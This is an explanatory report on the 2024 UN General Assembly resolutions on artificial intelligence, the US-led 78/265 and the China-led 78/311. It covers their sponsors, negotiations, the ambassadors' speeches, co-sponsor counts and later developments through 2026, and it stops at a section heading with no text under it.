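# Who led the 2024 UN General Assembly resolutions on artificial intelligence

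## The two resolutions, their sponsors and how the Assembly adopts a text

The United States led the UN General Assembly's first resolution devoted to artificial intelligence, and China led the second. Linda Thomas-Greenfield, then the American ambassador to the UN, introduced the first text on 21 March 2024, and the Assembly adopted it that day as Resolution 78/265. Fu Cong, the Chinese ambassador, introduced the second on 1 July 2024, and it became Resolution 78/311. The numbers mean that these were resolutions 265 and 311 of the Assembly's seventy-eighth annual session.

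In the US-led resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), governments undertake to promote safe and widely available AI that can help them reach the Sustainable Development Goals, the 17 development targets that UN members set in 2015 for 2030. The China-led resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), focuses on capacity-building, meaning help with the skills, infrastructure, money and institutions a country needs to use and govern AI. Both address the digital divide, the gap in access to digital technology between and within countries, and both exclude military AI. No country asked for a vote on either. China co-sponsored the US-led text, and Khushboo Razdan of the *South China Morning Post* listed the United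 States among the sponsors of the China-led one.

### The two ambassadors

Each ambassador's formal title is permanent representative, which means the head of a country's mission, in effect its embassy, at UN headquarters in New York. Thomas-Greenfield held the post from February 2021 to January 2025, nearly the whole of Joe Biden's presidency. She had previously spent about 35 years in the US Foreign Service, where she was ambassador to Liberia and then ran the State Department's Africa bureau. That experience was useful in an Assembly where African states hold 54 votes. Mike Waltz, previously Donald Trump's national security adviser, took the post in September 2025.

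Fu became China's permanent representative in April 2024, after the Assembly had adopted the American resolution. A photograph in the Bulgarian news agency BTA's *United Nations China US Artificial Intelligence* shows him addressing the Security Council in that role on 24 April. He introduced his own resolution less than three months after taking the post. He already knew related subjects, having headed the arms-control department of China's foreign ministry and then China's mission to the European Union, which was negotiating its AI Act while he was in Brussels. He was still permanent representative at the end of 2025.

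### The setting in 2023

Governments had spent much of 2023 writing principles for AI, mostly in small groups. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024), a note published for the American Society of International Law, lists many of these efforts. In October, Xi Jinping presented China's Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum. The same month, Biden signed an executive order on AI that directed the United States to lead efforts towards an international framework for the technology. In November, Britain hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, agreeing on the need to identify the risks of AI and build policy around them.

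UN Secretary-General António Guterres had separately set up a panel of outside experts, the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, which issued an interim report on 21 December 2023. The preamble of the American draft of March 2024 takes note of that report and looks forward to the final version.

No text on AI yet had the backing of all 193 member states. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Associated Press that the United States went to the Assembly to have "a truly global conversation" about managing AI, as Lederer reported in *The UN adopts a resolution backing efforts to ensure artificial intelligence* (2024). The choice of forum probably also shaped the subject. Most Assembly members are developing countries, and most of those were not represented at the Bletchley summit. A sponsor who wants them to sign on has to talk about what AI can do for them.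 Both sponsors filed their drafts under agenda item 13, which covers follow-up to the UN's big economic and social conferences and is separate from the disarmament items.

### How a country leads a resolution

Any member state can write a draft resolution. *Action Phase*, a United Nations guide for people who run student simulations of the Assembly, calls the country that does so the "main sponsor". "Lead sponsor" means the same thing and describes the job better, because this country drafts the text, runs the negotiations and introduces the result to the Assembly.

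Most of the work on a resolution happens in private. Each mission divides the Assembly's agenda among its diplomats, and the one covering the subject, often mid-ranking, usually manages the first version, or "zero draft". The capital has to clear this draft, which for a subject like AI can involve the foreign ministry and the departments that handle technology, trade and security. In the American case it also involved the White House, where Sullivan was publicly arguing for the text in early March. Other missions send the draft to their capitals and wait for instructions. The United Nations' *How does a Security Council resolution get adopted?* describes drafts circulating by e-mail, comments coming back in person or over WhatsApp, and some questions going to the capitals. Assembly drafts circulate in much the same way, but to far more recipients than the Council's 15 members.

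Informal consultations come next. The lead sponsor's diplomats go through the draft with other missions, collect objections and produce new versions. For texts that go straight to the plenary, the meeting of the full membership, sponsors normally finish these consultations first and then officially submit what the United Nations guide calls the "best version possible". The American talks took several months and involved more than 120 countries, including Russia, China and Cuba, according to the officials Lederer quoted.

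Each of the 193 members has one vote, and a simple majority of those voting carries most resolutions, as Ruder, Nakano and Aeschlimann explain in *The GA Handbook* (2017). Resolutions on peace and security, membership and the budget need two-thirds. A large country sponsoring a resolution on other subjects therefore hardly needs to accommodate so many others to win. But principles meant for the whole world lose much of their point if forty governments vote against them, so the sponsor tries for consensus. This gives every mission some leverage, because a single formal objection is enough to block consensus. The leverage is limited, because a mission that holds out too long may provoke a vote, lose it, and lose the concessions it had already won.

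A draft becomes official when its sponsor tables it, which means submitting it under a specific agenda item with a list of the first co-sponsors. A co-sponsor is a country that puts its name to the draft on or before the day of adoption. The Secretariat, the UN's permanent staff, formats the text, translates it into the six official languages and sends it to every member as an "L-document" (L for limited distribution). The American draft became A/78/L.49 and the Chinese one A/78/L.86. Members must have the document at least a day before they act on it, unless the Assembly waives that rule.

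Lists of co-sponsors usually start short. The UN General Assembly issued L.49 with 55 co-sponsors, including the United States, and the first page of L.86 lists 28, including China. Many more countries signed each text later. A Secretariat official reads the late names aloud in the plenary, and the list closes as soon as the Assembly adopts the text.

The drafts do not identify which country led. They list sponsors alphabetically, so the American draft begins with Albania and the Chinese one with Algeria, and the published resolution omits the list. The speaker who introduced each text is better evidence of who led. For the first resolution, the UN General Assembly's *63rd plenary meeting* (2024), the official verbatim record, records the President giving the floor to the United States to introduce L.49 and Thomas-Greenfield speaking.

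### Adoption without a vote

Adoption, the last step, takes under a minute. On 21 March the Assembly's President, Dennis Francis of Trinidad and Tobago, asked whether he could take it that the Assembly wished to adopt the draft. Nobody objected, so it became a resolution. The Assembly routinely adopts texts this way. The United Nations' *Worried about Increasing Extreme Violence Worldwide* records that on 1 July it adopted the Chinese text and three others without a vote. The other three created World Fair Play Day, World Kiswahili Language Day and World Conjoined Twins Day.

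In the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, consensus means that no member found anything in the text so disagreeable that it had to force a vote. Many governments let a resolution through while disliking parts of it. Lederer took consensus to mean that Resolution 78/265 had the support of all 193 members, and Razdan called the adoption of Resolution 78/311 unanimous. Both descriptions suggest more agreement than consensus requires.

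A government in that position can make an explanation of position, a statement, given when the text is adopted, of how it interprets the text or what it dislikes in it. Mexico, which had not co-sponsored the American text, wanted to make one on 21 March. By the time its delegate got the floor, the Assembly had moved on to a resolution about peace and trust. Francis ruled that the AI item was closed and that the request had come too late. The delegate replied for the record that Mexico had asked in time. The official account of the meeting does not include Mexico's views on the text.

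Explanations of position are for countries that have not sponsored the text, so a sponsor has to state its own interpretation elsewhere. Both resolutions refer to technology transfer on "mutually agreed terms", which means the owner of the technology must consent. In her introduction, Thomas-Greenfield stated for the record that the United States took the phrase to mean transfer on a voluntary basis.

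### What a resolution can do

Neither resolution binds any state. Article 10 of the UN Charter lets the Assembly "make recommendations" to members. UNITAR's *Guidelines for United Nations Resolutions* (2020), a handbook from the UN's training institute for diplomats, contrasts this with the Security Council's power to impose obligations under Chapter VII. The American Society of International Law's note adds that Resolution 78/265 creates no rules, starts no treaty negotiation and proposes no international body to govern AI.

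Resolutions are still useful, and their most lasting contribution may be their wording. A resolution opens with a preamble, which recalls earlier texts and gives the reasons for acting. Numbered operative paragraphs follow, in which the Assembly decides, requests or encourages something. Once diplomats have argued over a phrase in either part, they tend to reuse it so they don't have to argue over it again. The phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" in the American resolution's title came from Biden's executive order. By July the Assembly was using the same three adjectives in a text that China had drafted.

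A resolution can also assign work to the UN's own staff and agencies. States may treat the text as advice, but according to UNITAR, every resolution is a mandate for the Secretariat. In operative paragraph 10 of the American text, the Assembly calls on UN agencies, funds and programmes to study the effects of AI, report on progress and help developing countries build capacity. It asks them to do this "within their respective mandates and resources", so the paragraph provides no new money. Such limits are common. If a text would require new spending, the Secretary-General has to estimate the expense and the Assembly's budget committee has to consider it before adoption, which delays the process and gives opponents another chance to object.

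The two 2024 resolutions offer principles and requests, but the Assembly can also create institutions when enough members want it to. In August 2025 it adopted a resolution setting up a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* reports.

### Dates

The Assembly adopted the first resolution on 21 March 2024. Some summaries give 11 March, which is the date on the draft. The UN's catalogue also lists 1 April and 5 July 2024, but those are the dates when the UN published the final texts, not when the Assembly adopted them.

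- 11 March 2024: date of the US-led draft, A/78/L.49
- 21 March 2024: the Assembly adopts it without a vote, at its 63rd plenary meeting, as Resolution 78/265
- 25 June 2024: date of the China-led draft, A/78/L.86
- 1 July 2024: the Assembly adopts it without a vote, at its 97th plenary meeting, as Resolution 78/311

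## How the United States negotiated and presented its resolution

American diplomats negotiated Resolution 78/265 from about December 2023 to mid-March 2024. Shortly before the adoption, a senior US official told the Associated Press that over about three months the Americans had spent 42 hours in negotiating sessions and hundreds of hours in talks with individual countries, and that the text had gone through several drafts.

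The UN does not publish drafts of that kind, so the official documents start with L.49. When Thomas-Greenfield introduced the text, she thanked "a diverse collection of negotiators" for their edits but did not identify who changed what, according to the UN General Assembly's verbatim record.

One disagreement is visible, over technology transfer. It was the only point on which she put an American interpretation on record, saying that transfer must be voluntary. Developing countries have asked for technology at the UN for decades, and the United States has long resisted wording that might require companies to hand over what they own. The United States probably accepted a phrase it would not have chosen, since it was the lead sponsor and still felt the need to interpret the text.

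Leaving out military AI also made consensus much easier, judging by a vote later that year in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* records that Russia and North Korea voted against a mild draft on AI in the military domain. The draft still passed by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions, but the same objections would have prevented a resolution from passing without a vote.

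The White House presented the resolution modestly, with Sullivan describing it to the Associated Press as a "baseline set of principles" for developing and using AI. More than 120 governments were unlikely to agree on much more in three months.

### Counting the sponsors

The resolution had 123 sponsors, including the United States. The UN General Assembly's draft listed 55, and on 21 March a Secretariat official read out 71 names to add, but three of them (Djibouti, North Macedonia and Sierra Leone) were already on the draft.

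Press counts of the resolution's sponsors differ mostly over whether to include the United States. Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024), a repost of a UN News story, reports backing from "more than 120 other Member States", which fits the 122 sponsors besides the United States. The Morning Star, a British newspaper, described a text spearheaded by the United States and co-sponsored by 123 countries, which seems to imply 124 in all. The Americans also said they had consulted "more than 120" countries, but this group only partly overlaps with the sponsors. Russia and Cuba, for example, took part in the talks but did not co-sponsor the resolution.

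Some reports name Russia as a backer, probably because it took part in the negotiations and did not ask for a vote before the text passed, but a country can do both without being a sponsor.

The list of sponsors more than doubled in the ten days between the date of the draft and its adoption. European countries made up nearly half of the first 55. The later sponsors included Asia's five most populous countries (India, China, Indonesia, Pakistan and Bangladesh), several Gulf states, and the eight European Union members that had not yet signed. Support was lower in Africa, where 22 of 54 states sponsored the text, although the ambassador in charge had spent much of her career on the continent.

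China was among the late cosponsors, joining after the wording was settled, when it could no longer change the text. Its support was still valuable to the Americans because it made the resolution hard to dismiss as a project of the United States and its allies.

### What Thomas-Greenfield told the Assembly

The Assembly reached the AI text at the end of a long morning meeting, most of which had gone to the International Day for the Elimination of Racial Discrimination. Guterres had already raised AI in that part of the meeting, in a message calling on technology firms to deal urgently with racial bias in their systems. Thomas-Greenfield also spoke in that part, about growing up in Louisiana. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*, she recalled a bus boycott in Baton Rouge that took place when she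 was a few months old.

Her speech on the resolution began with the dangers of AI, which she said poses "existential, universal challenges". As examples, she cited deepfakes in a year when more than half the world's population would be choosing leaders, algorithms that worsen discrimination, and generative AI that could disrupt work in nearly every industry. She did not mention human extinction, which is what "existential" usually refers to in debates about AI risk.

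She then spent longer on the benefits, choosing ones that would be useful to health and agriculture ministers in poor countries. She said AI was helping doctors find disease earlier, scientists predict floods and earthquakes, and farmers monitor their soil. She also said it was helping civil society document human rights abuses, a more typical theme of American foreign policy. She argued that the world had fallen behind on the Sustainable Development Goals and that AI could help it catch up if everyone had access to it.

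The American ambassador said adopting the text would reaffirm that governments should build capacity and close digital divides, and that nobody, including governments, should use AI to undermine peace or repress human rights. She said it would also reaffirm that even well-meaning developers need help finding flaws and bias in their systems, and that private companies must act responsibly when they design and launch new ones. Her point about companies is notable because most of the leading AI companies were American.

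Thomas-Greenfield took care to present the resolution as following earlier efforts. She credited the Bletchley Declaration and the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental forum then led by India. She also named the Hiroshima process, which Japan had led in the Group of Seven, and the AI principles of the Group of 20 and of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies. The only national programme she named was a half-billion-dollar effort, led by Vice-President Kamala Harris, to bring women into the digital economy. The United States had joined or endorsed every international initiative she named. She did not mention Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, although China had by then co-sponsored the US resolution.

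She also said the resolution was meant to "amplify the work" of existing UN bodies, such as UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union, which sets telecoms standards. It was also meant to complement the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI and the negotiations on a Global Digital Compact (a set of commitments on digital technology), both of which were still under way. She hoped the way countries had negotiated this text would be a model for talks elsewhere, including on the military use of AI.

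### Mexico's request for the floor

No other country spoke about the resolution before the Assembly adopted it. The verbatim record helps explain how Mexico's delegate, Ms. Curzio Vila, missed her turn afterwards. Francis announced the adoption and closed the agenda item in his next sentence, without inviting explanations of position. She got the floor only when he invited them after the following text.

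The gavel and the closure came one sentence apart, so the disagreement over whether Mexico had asked in time may have been about a few seconds. The UN's press summary of the meeting does not mention the exchange.

Mexico could have asked for a vote before the resolution was adopted but did not, so its reservations cannot have been strong enough for it to block the text. Its later statements at the UN suggest that it wants the organisation involved in AI, but they do not explain what it disliked about the American text in 2024.

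### The American position after January 2025

The United States supported a General Assembly resolution on military AI in 2024. In 2025, after the Trump administration took office in January, it voted against a similar one, alongside Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The American delegation warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over a critical technology. The association, which campaigns for arms control, connected the vote to President Trump's talk of a race for global dominance in AI.

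The United States also opposed a second text that year, on the risks of putting AI into the command systems of nuclear weapons. By the United Nations count, 118 countries voted in favour and nine against, including France and Russia. Nuclear powers have their own reasons to dislike such a text, so the first vote is better evidence of a change in American policy on AI.

The change took longer to appear on civilian AI. Digital Policy Alert's *UN General Assembly adopted resolution on establishment of Independent International Scientific Panel* dates the Assembly's creation of the scientific panel and the global dialogue to 26 August 2025. The panel's 40 experts assess the risks, opportunities and effects of AI, and governments are to discuss policy in the dialogue. Neither the United States nor China led this resolution. Spain and Costa Rica steered the negotiations as co-facilitators, brokering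 the text on behalf of the whole membership.

The Assembly adopted it by consensus, and the United Nations summary of the meeting contains no American comment on it. That same morning, the American delegate called for a vote on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it. The United States could have done the same with the AI text but chose not to.

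In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. When the General Assembly met on 12 February 2026 to appoint the AI panel's 40 members, the American delegate asked for a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* quotes her as calling the panel and the dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She objected to the panel "as currently constituted", but probably would not have accepted a different one, since she said the UN should stick to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and stay away from technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

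The Assembly appointed the members anyway, by 117 votes to 2, for terms that run to February 2029. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained; Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated. Paraguay, Tunisia and Ukraine had all sponsored the American resolution in 2024. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*. China's delegate asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue. Mexico's delegate said his country very much regretted that anyone had requested a vote.

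When the United States opposed the scientific panel in 2026, it did not contradict the text of Resolution 78/265, which proposed no such body, but it was objecting to the outcome of processes that its ambassador had endorsed in 2024. Thomas-Greenfield had told the Assembly that the resolution was meant to complement the Global Digital Compact and the advisory body's work. The advisory body later recommended a scientific panel and a policy dialogue, and the compact, which the Assembly adopted in September 2024, committed members to set up both.

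### The Russian draft of November 2026

In late November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, where all members discuss economic and financial questions, approved a draft on AI governance that Russia had introduced, by 79 votes to 57 with 47 abstentions. These figures come from EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which summarises the UN press release "Second Committee Approves 13 Resolutions, amid Divisions over AI Governance, International Trade". Two Russian outlets, Kommersant in *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) and Sputnik in *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), give 42 abstentions. The figure of 47 is safer because it originates with the UN.

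The committee must have voted by 24 November, New York time, not on 25 November as EconoTimes reports. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, published its story at 04:49 GMT on the 25th, which was 23:49 on the 24th in New York.

On paper, the draft was moderate. It would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss civilian AI in development, and it addresses support for the panel and the dialogue. Like the American text, it leaves out military uses. Kommersant quotes a passage saying that human rights must be "respected, protected and promoted" throughout the life cycle of AI systems, which is wording from Resolution 78/265. Russia had declined to sponsor the American text in 2024 but used this language in its own draft two and a half years later.

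Russia had only four co-sponsors, Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua, none of which had sponsored the American text. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, presented the vote as a win for countries that want a digital future without a few states and corporations dictating it, and accused Western governments of using pretexts to delay decisions.

The objections varied. The United States complained that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Britain pointed out that it lacked consensus. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, argued that Russia was trying to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions there had started. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its concerns mainly procedural. Almost all of these governments had voted for the scientific panel in February, so the 57 votes do not mean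 that 57 governments had come to share the American view that the UN should leave AI alone.

Mexico voted in favour but called for respect for the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the dialogue. Zambia, one of the first 55 sponsors of the American resolution, abstained because nobody had secured money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the next round of the dialogue.

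The United States and China led the 2024 resolutions. EconoTimes lists the United States among the objectors but does not give its vote, which was almost certainly a no. Neither EconoTimes nor the Russian outlets report how China voted. A yes is plausible because China had backed the panel in February and the draft supports the panel, but China could also have been among the 47 countries that abstained.

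The committee also lacked consensus on most other texts the day it voted on AI, taking recorded votes on 12 of the 13 it approved. The United States was one of three countries that voted against a draft on trade and development, and it refused to support one on sand and dust storms because the text mentioned meetings hosted in Tehran. An American vote against a UN resolution in late 2026 was therefore weaker evidence of a specific policy on AI than it would have been in 2024. Still, the AI draft drew 57 votes against, compared with three each for the trade and storms drafts.

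The draft becomes a resolution only if the plenary adopts it, because a committee's approval is just a recommendation. The plenary was due to consider it in December 2026. The same 193 countries vote there, so the draft will probably pass, unless Russia rewrites it to win over some of its opponents or enough of the abstainers vote no.

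## How China negotiated and presented its resolution

China announced its plans about five weeks after the Assembly adopted the US resolution. On 25 April 2024, Tao Wang, a spokeswoman for the Chinese mission, said China was preparing a resolution to help developing countries benefit from AI, according to The Business Standard's *China prepares UN resolution to tap AI for good*. She gave few details, but said the resolution would complement other countries' initiatives and that China wanted consensus as soon as possible. The draft that became Resolution 78/311 is dated 25 June, two months after Wang's announcement, but the talks may have begun earlier.

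Xinhua's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024) reports that China held four rounds of consultations with member states, as well as bilateral exchanges. The story, from China's state news agency, is meant to show how open the process was. American officials had been more specific about their own talks, saying how many hours they spent and how many countries they consulted. Fu told the Assembly that China had "fully listened to and actively taken on board the reasonable views" of other members, but Xinhua does not report whose views these were.

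### Signs of compromise in the text

China's earlier drafts are not public either, so the final wording is the best evidence of what it conceded. A spokesperson for the Chinese mission said the resolution fully reflected the core of Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, according to Xinhua's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024). But the draft never mentions the initiative. It also leaves out two of the initiative's themes, respect for national sovereignty and opposition to "unilateral coercive measures", a term many governments at the UN use for sanctions.

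The resolution comes closest to mentioning sanctions in its preamble, where the UN General Assembly notes with concern that actions contrary to international law and the UN Charter could hinder the development of AI. China can read this as a complaint about American technology controls, but the United States considers those controls lawful and can take the line to be about others. Diplomats often settle on such wording when they can't agree on something blunter, although China may never have proposed anything blunter.

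The wording on the UN's role is also weaker than China's own position. Fu said China wanted to highlight the UN's central role in governing AI. In the text, the Assembly supports a "central and coordinating role" for the UN in international development cooperation, a much older and less contested function. It calls the UN's role in AI capacity-building only "important". Governments that preferred to discuss AI rules in smaller groups, such as the Group of Seven, conceded nothing by accepting this wording.

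Several qualifications protect owners of AI technology. The resolution calls for equal opportunities in AI "while respecting intellectual property rights" and makes joint research laboratories voluntary. The preamble praises open-source software and open models but adds "among other methods and business models", which leaves room for the closed models that most leading American companies sell. It also mentions the risks of openness. Western governments probably asked for some of these phrases, but China has its own technology companies to protect and could have written others itself. Changes by developing countries are harder to detect because China aimed the draft at their needs from the start.

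### How the United States came to sponsor it

Nate Evans, spokesperson for the US mission, gave the American account of the talks on 2 July, the day after the adoption. He said that negotiators had shaped the text to "further the vision and approach the U.S. set out in March", as quoted by Lederer in *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. Evans also said the United States had worked with developing and developed countries to strengthen the text, so that it reaffirmed safe, secure and trustworthy AI that respects human rights. His statement to the press took the place of an explanation of position, which the United States could not make because it was a sponsor.

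The text is consistent with Evans's statement. Its preamble reaffirms Resolution 78/265 by name, and the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" appears four more times. But China had its own reason to use the phrase, since the whole Assembly had already accepted it. So Evans's statement is good evidence that the United States took part and was satisfied with the result, but weaker evidence that American diplomats wrote any particular line.

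The United States was not on the 25 June list of sponsors. *UN adopts resolution on AI that China proposed* (Zhang, 2024), a report for the state-run China Daily, calls it a "last-minute addition". Bloomberg's *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024) says China had joined the American text "at the last minute" in March. Neither government gave a detailed public reason for signing, but the United States was probably partly returning the favour. Refusing would have looked petty to the developing countries that both powers were courting, and sponsoring a non-binding text committed it to little. The two governments had also held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May.

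### Counting the sponsors

Resolution 78/311 had 143 sponsors including China, 20 more than the American text. The UN General Assembly catalogue lists 28 countries on the draft and 117 additional names, but two of the additional names, Equatorial Guinea and Gabon, were already on the draft. Xinhua wrote of "over 140 countries saying yes", which makes sponsorship sound like a vote, although the 50 countries that did not sponsor the text also let it pass.

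Half of the first 28 sponsors were African. None belonged to the Group of Seven or the European Union, and several, including Cuba, Iran, Syria and Venezuela, were under American sanctions. Only Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia were among the first sponsors of both the Chinese and American drafts.

By 1 July the list of sponsors had changed greatly and included the whole Group of Seven and all five permanent members of the Security Council. Russia and Ukraine both sponsored the resolution, as did Israel and Iran. China had won over governments, including Russia and Cuba, that had declined to sponsor the American text. The difference in support was largest in Africa, where 39 of 54 states sponsored the Chinese text and 22 sponsored the American one. This was partly because developing countries can easily support a resolution that is wholly about helping them. China's long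 diplomatic and commercial effort in Africa probably helped as well.

Neither India nor Mexico sponsored the Chinese resolution, and Mexico had not sponsored the American one either. India was an American co-sponsor and the only member of the BRICS group of emerging economies that did not sponsor China's text. It has a long-running border dispute with China and competes with it for influence among developing countries, but its absence alone does not prove that either was the reason.

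Relations with Taiwan may explain some of the other gaps. None of the 11 UN members that then recognised Taiwan's government sponsored the Chinese text, though Paraguay had sponsored the American one. Lithuania was the only European Union member that did not sponsor the Chinese text. China had downgraded relations with Lithuania in 2021, after it allowed Taiwan to open an office in Vilnius with "Taiwanese" in its name.

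### Fu's speech to the Assembly

Fu presented the draft on behalf of 18 countries, according to Zhang. Six of them (Brazil, Ethiopia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates) had not been on the 25 June list. Naming them made the text look less like a project of China and its closest partners. Fu also had recent experience with this kind of work, since the Assembly had adopted another Chinese proposal, for an International Day for Dialogue among Civilizations, less than a month earlier.

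Fu began with unequal access to AI. He said AI was changing economies and societies everywhere, but people in most countries, especially developing ones, could not yet "truly access, use and benefit from AI". Thomas-Greenfield had opened her speech in March with deepfakes, discrimination and lost jobs. In the passages Xinhua quotes, Fu mentions risks in only half a sentence, saying that AI "might also pose potential risks and challenges".

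Much of the rest of his remarks placed the resolution within existing UN agreements. He cited the UN Charter; the 2030 Agenda, which contains the Sustainable Development Goals; the Addis Ababa Action Agenda on financing development; and the outcomes of the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN process that dates from the early 2000s. Thomas-Greenfield had relied more on recent AI initiatives, many of them from smaller groups of countries.

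Xinhua also reports Fu as saying that the unanimous adoption demonstrated China's "responsible attitude and leading role" in AI. He cannot have said this while introducing the draft, because the Assembly had not yet adopted it. Xinhua's other story includes nearly the same sentence without attributing it to anyone, so the words may have come from a press release by China's UN mission.

### What Fu told reporters

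After the meeting, Fu described the two resolutions as complementary. He said the American one was "more general", while China's focused on capacity-building (Lederer, 2024, *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution*). He thanked the United States for its "positive role" throughout and said he looked forward to working more closely with it.

He argued that the UN is the most representative and inclusive forum available. Razdan's *China-led resolution on artificial intelligence passes in United Nations General Assembly* quotes him as saying that a "fragmented approach" to AI would benefit nobody. Working through the UN also suits China's interests, because China belongs to neither the Group of Seven nor the OECD and can count on many friendly votes in the Assembly.

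Fu dropped the friendly tone when he turned to American restrictions. On 21 June, four days before the date of the Chinese draft, the US Treasury had proposed a rule on American investment in Chinese AI, computer chips and quantum computing. According to Michelle Nichols of Reuters, it would ban some investments and require investors to report others. "We are firmly opposed to these sanctions," Fu said. He argued that the rule would divide the world over AI standards and called on the United States to drop it.

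Fu said the American measures did not fit the "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI that the new resolution calls for. The United States had just sponsored the resolution, but that passage does not mention investment rules or export controls, and it applies to the "international community" rather than to any one government. The Treasury finalized its rule that October.

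He also said that China was taking part in talks in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons and broadly supported other countries' plans for an Assembly resolution on military AI later that year.

Outside reporters differed on how much the day mattered. Razdan called it a diplomatic win for Beijing. Bloomberg considered the resolution "largely symbolic" and more important for the contest between China and the United States than for its contents. Lederer saw the two countries as rivals that had still been cooperating on the first international steps. These views are compatible because each government had sponsored the other's text while competing to be seen as the leader.

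### Workshops and the Group of Friends

China began its follow-up within about two months, when its government and the UN Secretariat held a workshop on AI capacity-building in Shanghai. Representatives of nearly 40 countries attended. Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister, gave these details in a speech quoted in *Framing AI at the UN*, a study of Chinese diplomacy by Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło (2026).

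Wang gave the speech in late September 2024 at a meeting on AI capacity-building at the UN. China and Zambia co-hosted the meeting, according to UN Web TV's *High-level Meeting on International Cooperation on Capacity-building of Artificial Intelligence*. Wang offered to help build AI infrastructure in developing countries and promised short- and medium-term training courses, online and in person. China has presented its pledges as an action plan for carrying out the resolution.

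Wang also went further than the resolution. He called for a UN mechanism, open to all countries, to govern AI, and warned against judging AI governance by a single set of values. China had accepted several references to human rights in the July text, and his warning was probably aimed at Western governments that want to give such references more weight.

At the same meeting, Wang proposed that China and Zambia set up a Group of Friends, the UN's term for an informal group of countries interested in a subject. It first met in New York on 3 December 2024. More than 80 countries sent representatives, including the United States, Britain, France and Russia, according to China Daily's *China-proposed group to boost AI cooperation*. Attending a meeting does not make a country a member.

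The group held another event at the UN in May 2025, with more than 70 countries, according to the China Association for Science and Technology's *AI capacity-building event hosted by China and Zambia at UN* (2025). That account names only a few of those present, including France and Russia but not the United States or Britain. Fudan University, in Shanghai, reported more than 120 representatives from over 50 countries and international organisations at a later event. Attendance may be falling, though a founding meeting usually draws more diplomats than later events.

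These Chinese figures give only the number of countries that attended. A government deciding whether the programme is worth joining would also want to know how many people China has trained, how long the courses lasted and whether anyone used the skills at home.

Lingua Sinica, a website that follows China's AI diplomacy, questions the group's name, arguing that in Chinese Communist Party diplomacy "friends" are usually expected to accommodate China's core interests. That may be true of China's closer partners, but groups of friends are common at the UN, and the Americans and British who attended presumably did not think that attending committed them to anything.

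Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło, of the University of Lodz in Poland, examined 794 documents containing speeches by Chinese diplomats at the UN in 2024 and 2025. They labelled passages by theme and counted how often themes appeared together. Of the 412 overlaps between AI and another theme, 40% were with development and 29% with governance, but under 2% were with criticism of the West or of "hegemony". So Fu's emphasis on development on 1 July was typical of how China talks about AI at the UN. The study may miss some sharper language, though, because it examined speeches, and Fu complained about American investment rules to reporters.

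The same study describes China's approach as deliberately ambiguous. It argues that broad principles suit many political systems and help China avoid discussing surveillance, data governance and enforcement. It also describes capacity-building as a way for China to look good to future buyers of its technology. The counts support the point about emphasis but cannot show that the vagueness is deliberate. A sponsor also needs vague wording to get 143 governments behind one text.

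### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization at an AI conference in Shanghai. China's premier, Li Qiang, had proposed it a year earlier. The organisation began with 29 signatory countries, mostly low- and middle-income ones, according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026), an article on the news site Auton AI News.

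The numbers don't yet support Mills's description of the new organisation as a rival bloc that is drawing in poorer countries faster than the UN can reach them. The UN's own dialogue on AI governance, which first met in Geneva the same month, is open to all 193 members. In 2024 the Secretary-General's advisory body found that 118 countries took part in none of the main international AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Even if all 29 signatories were among those countries, the new organisation would have reached only about a quarter of them.

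Twenty-nine is also far below the 143 sponsors of 2024, but a smaller number was to be expected because joining an organisation is a bigger commitment than sponsoring a draft. The organisation focuses on technology transfer and development, as Resolution 78/311 does. Its creation is harder to reconcile with Fu's case for the UN and against fragmentation, because China has now set up a separate AI body, with its own membership, outside the UN.

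## What the two texts ask governments to do

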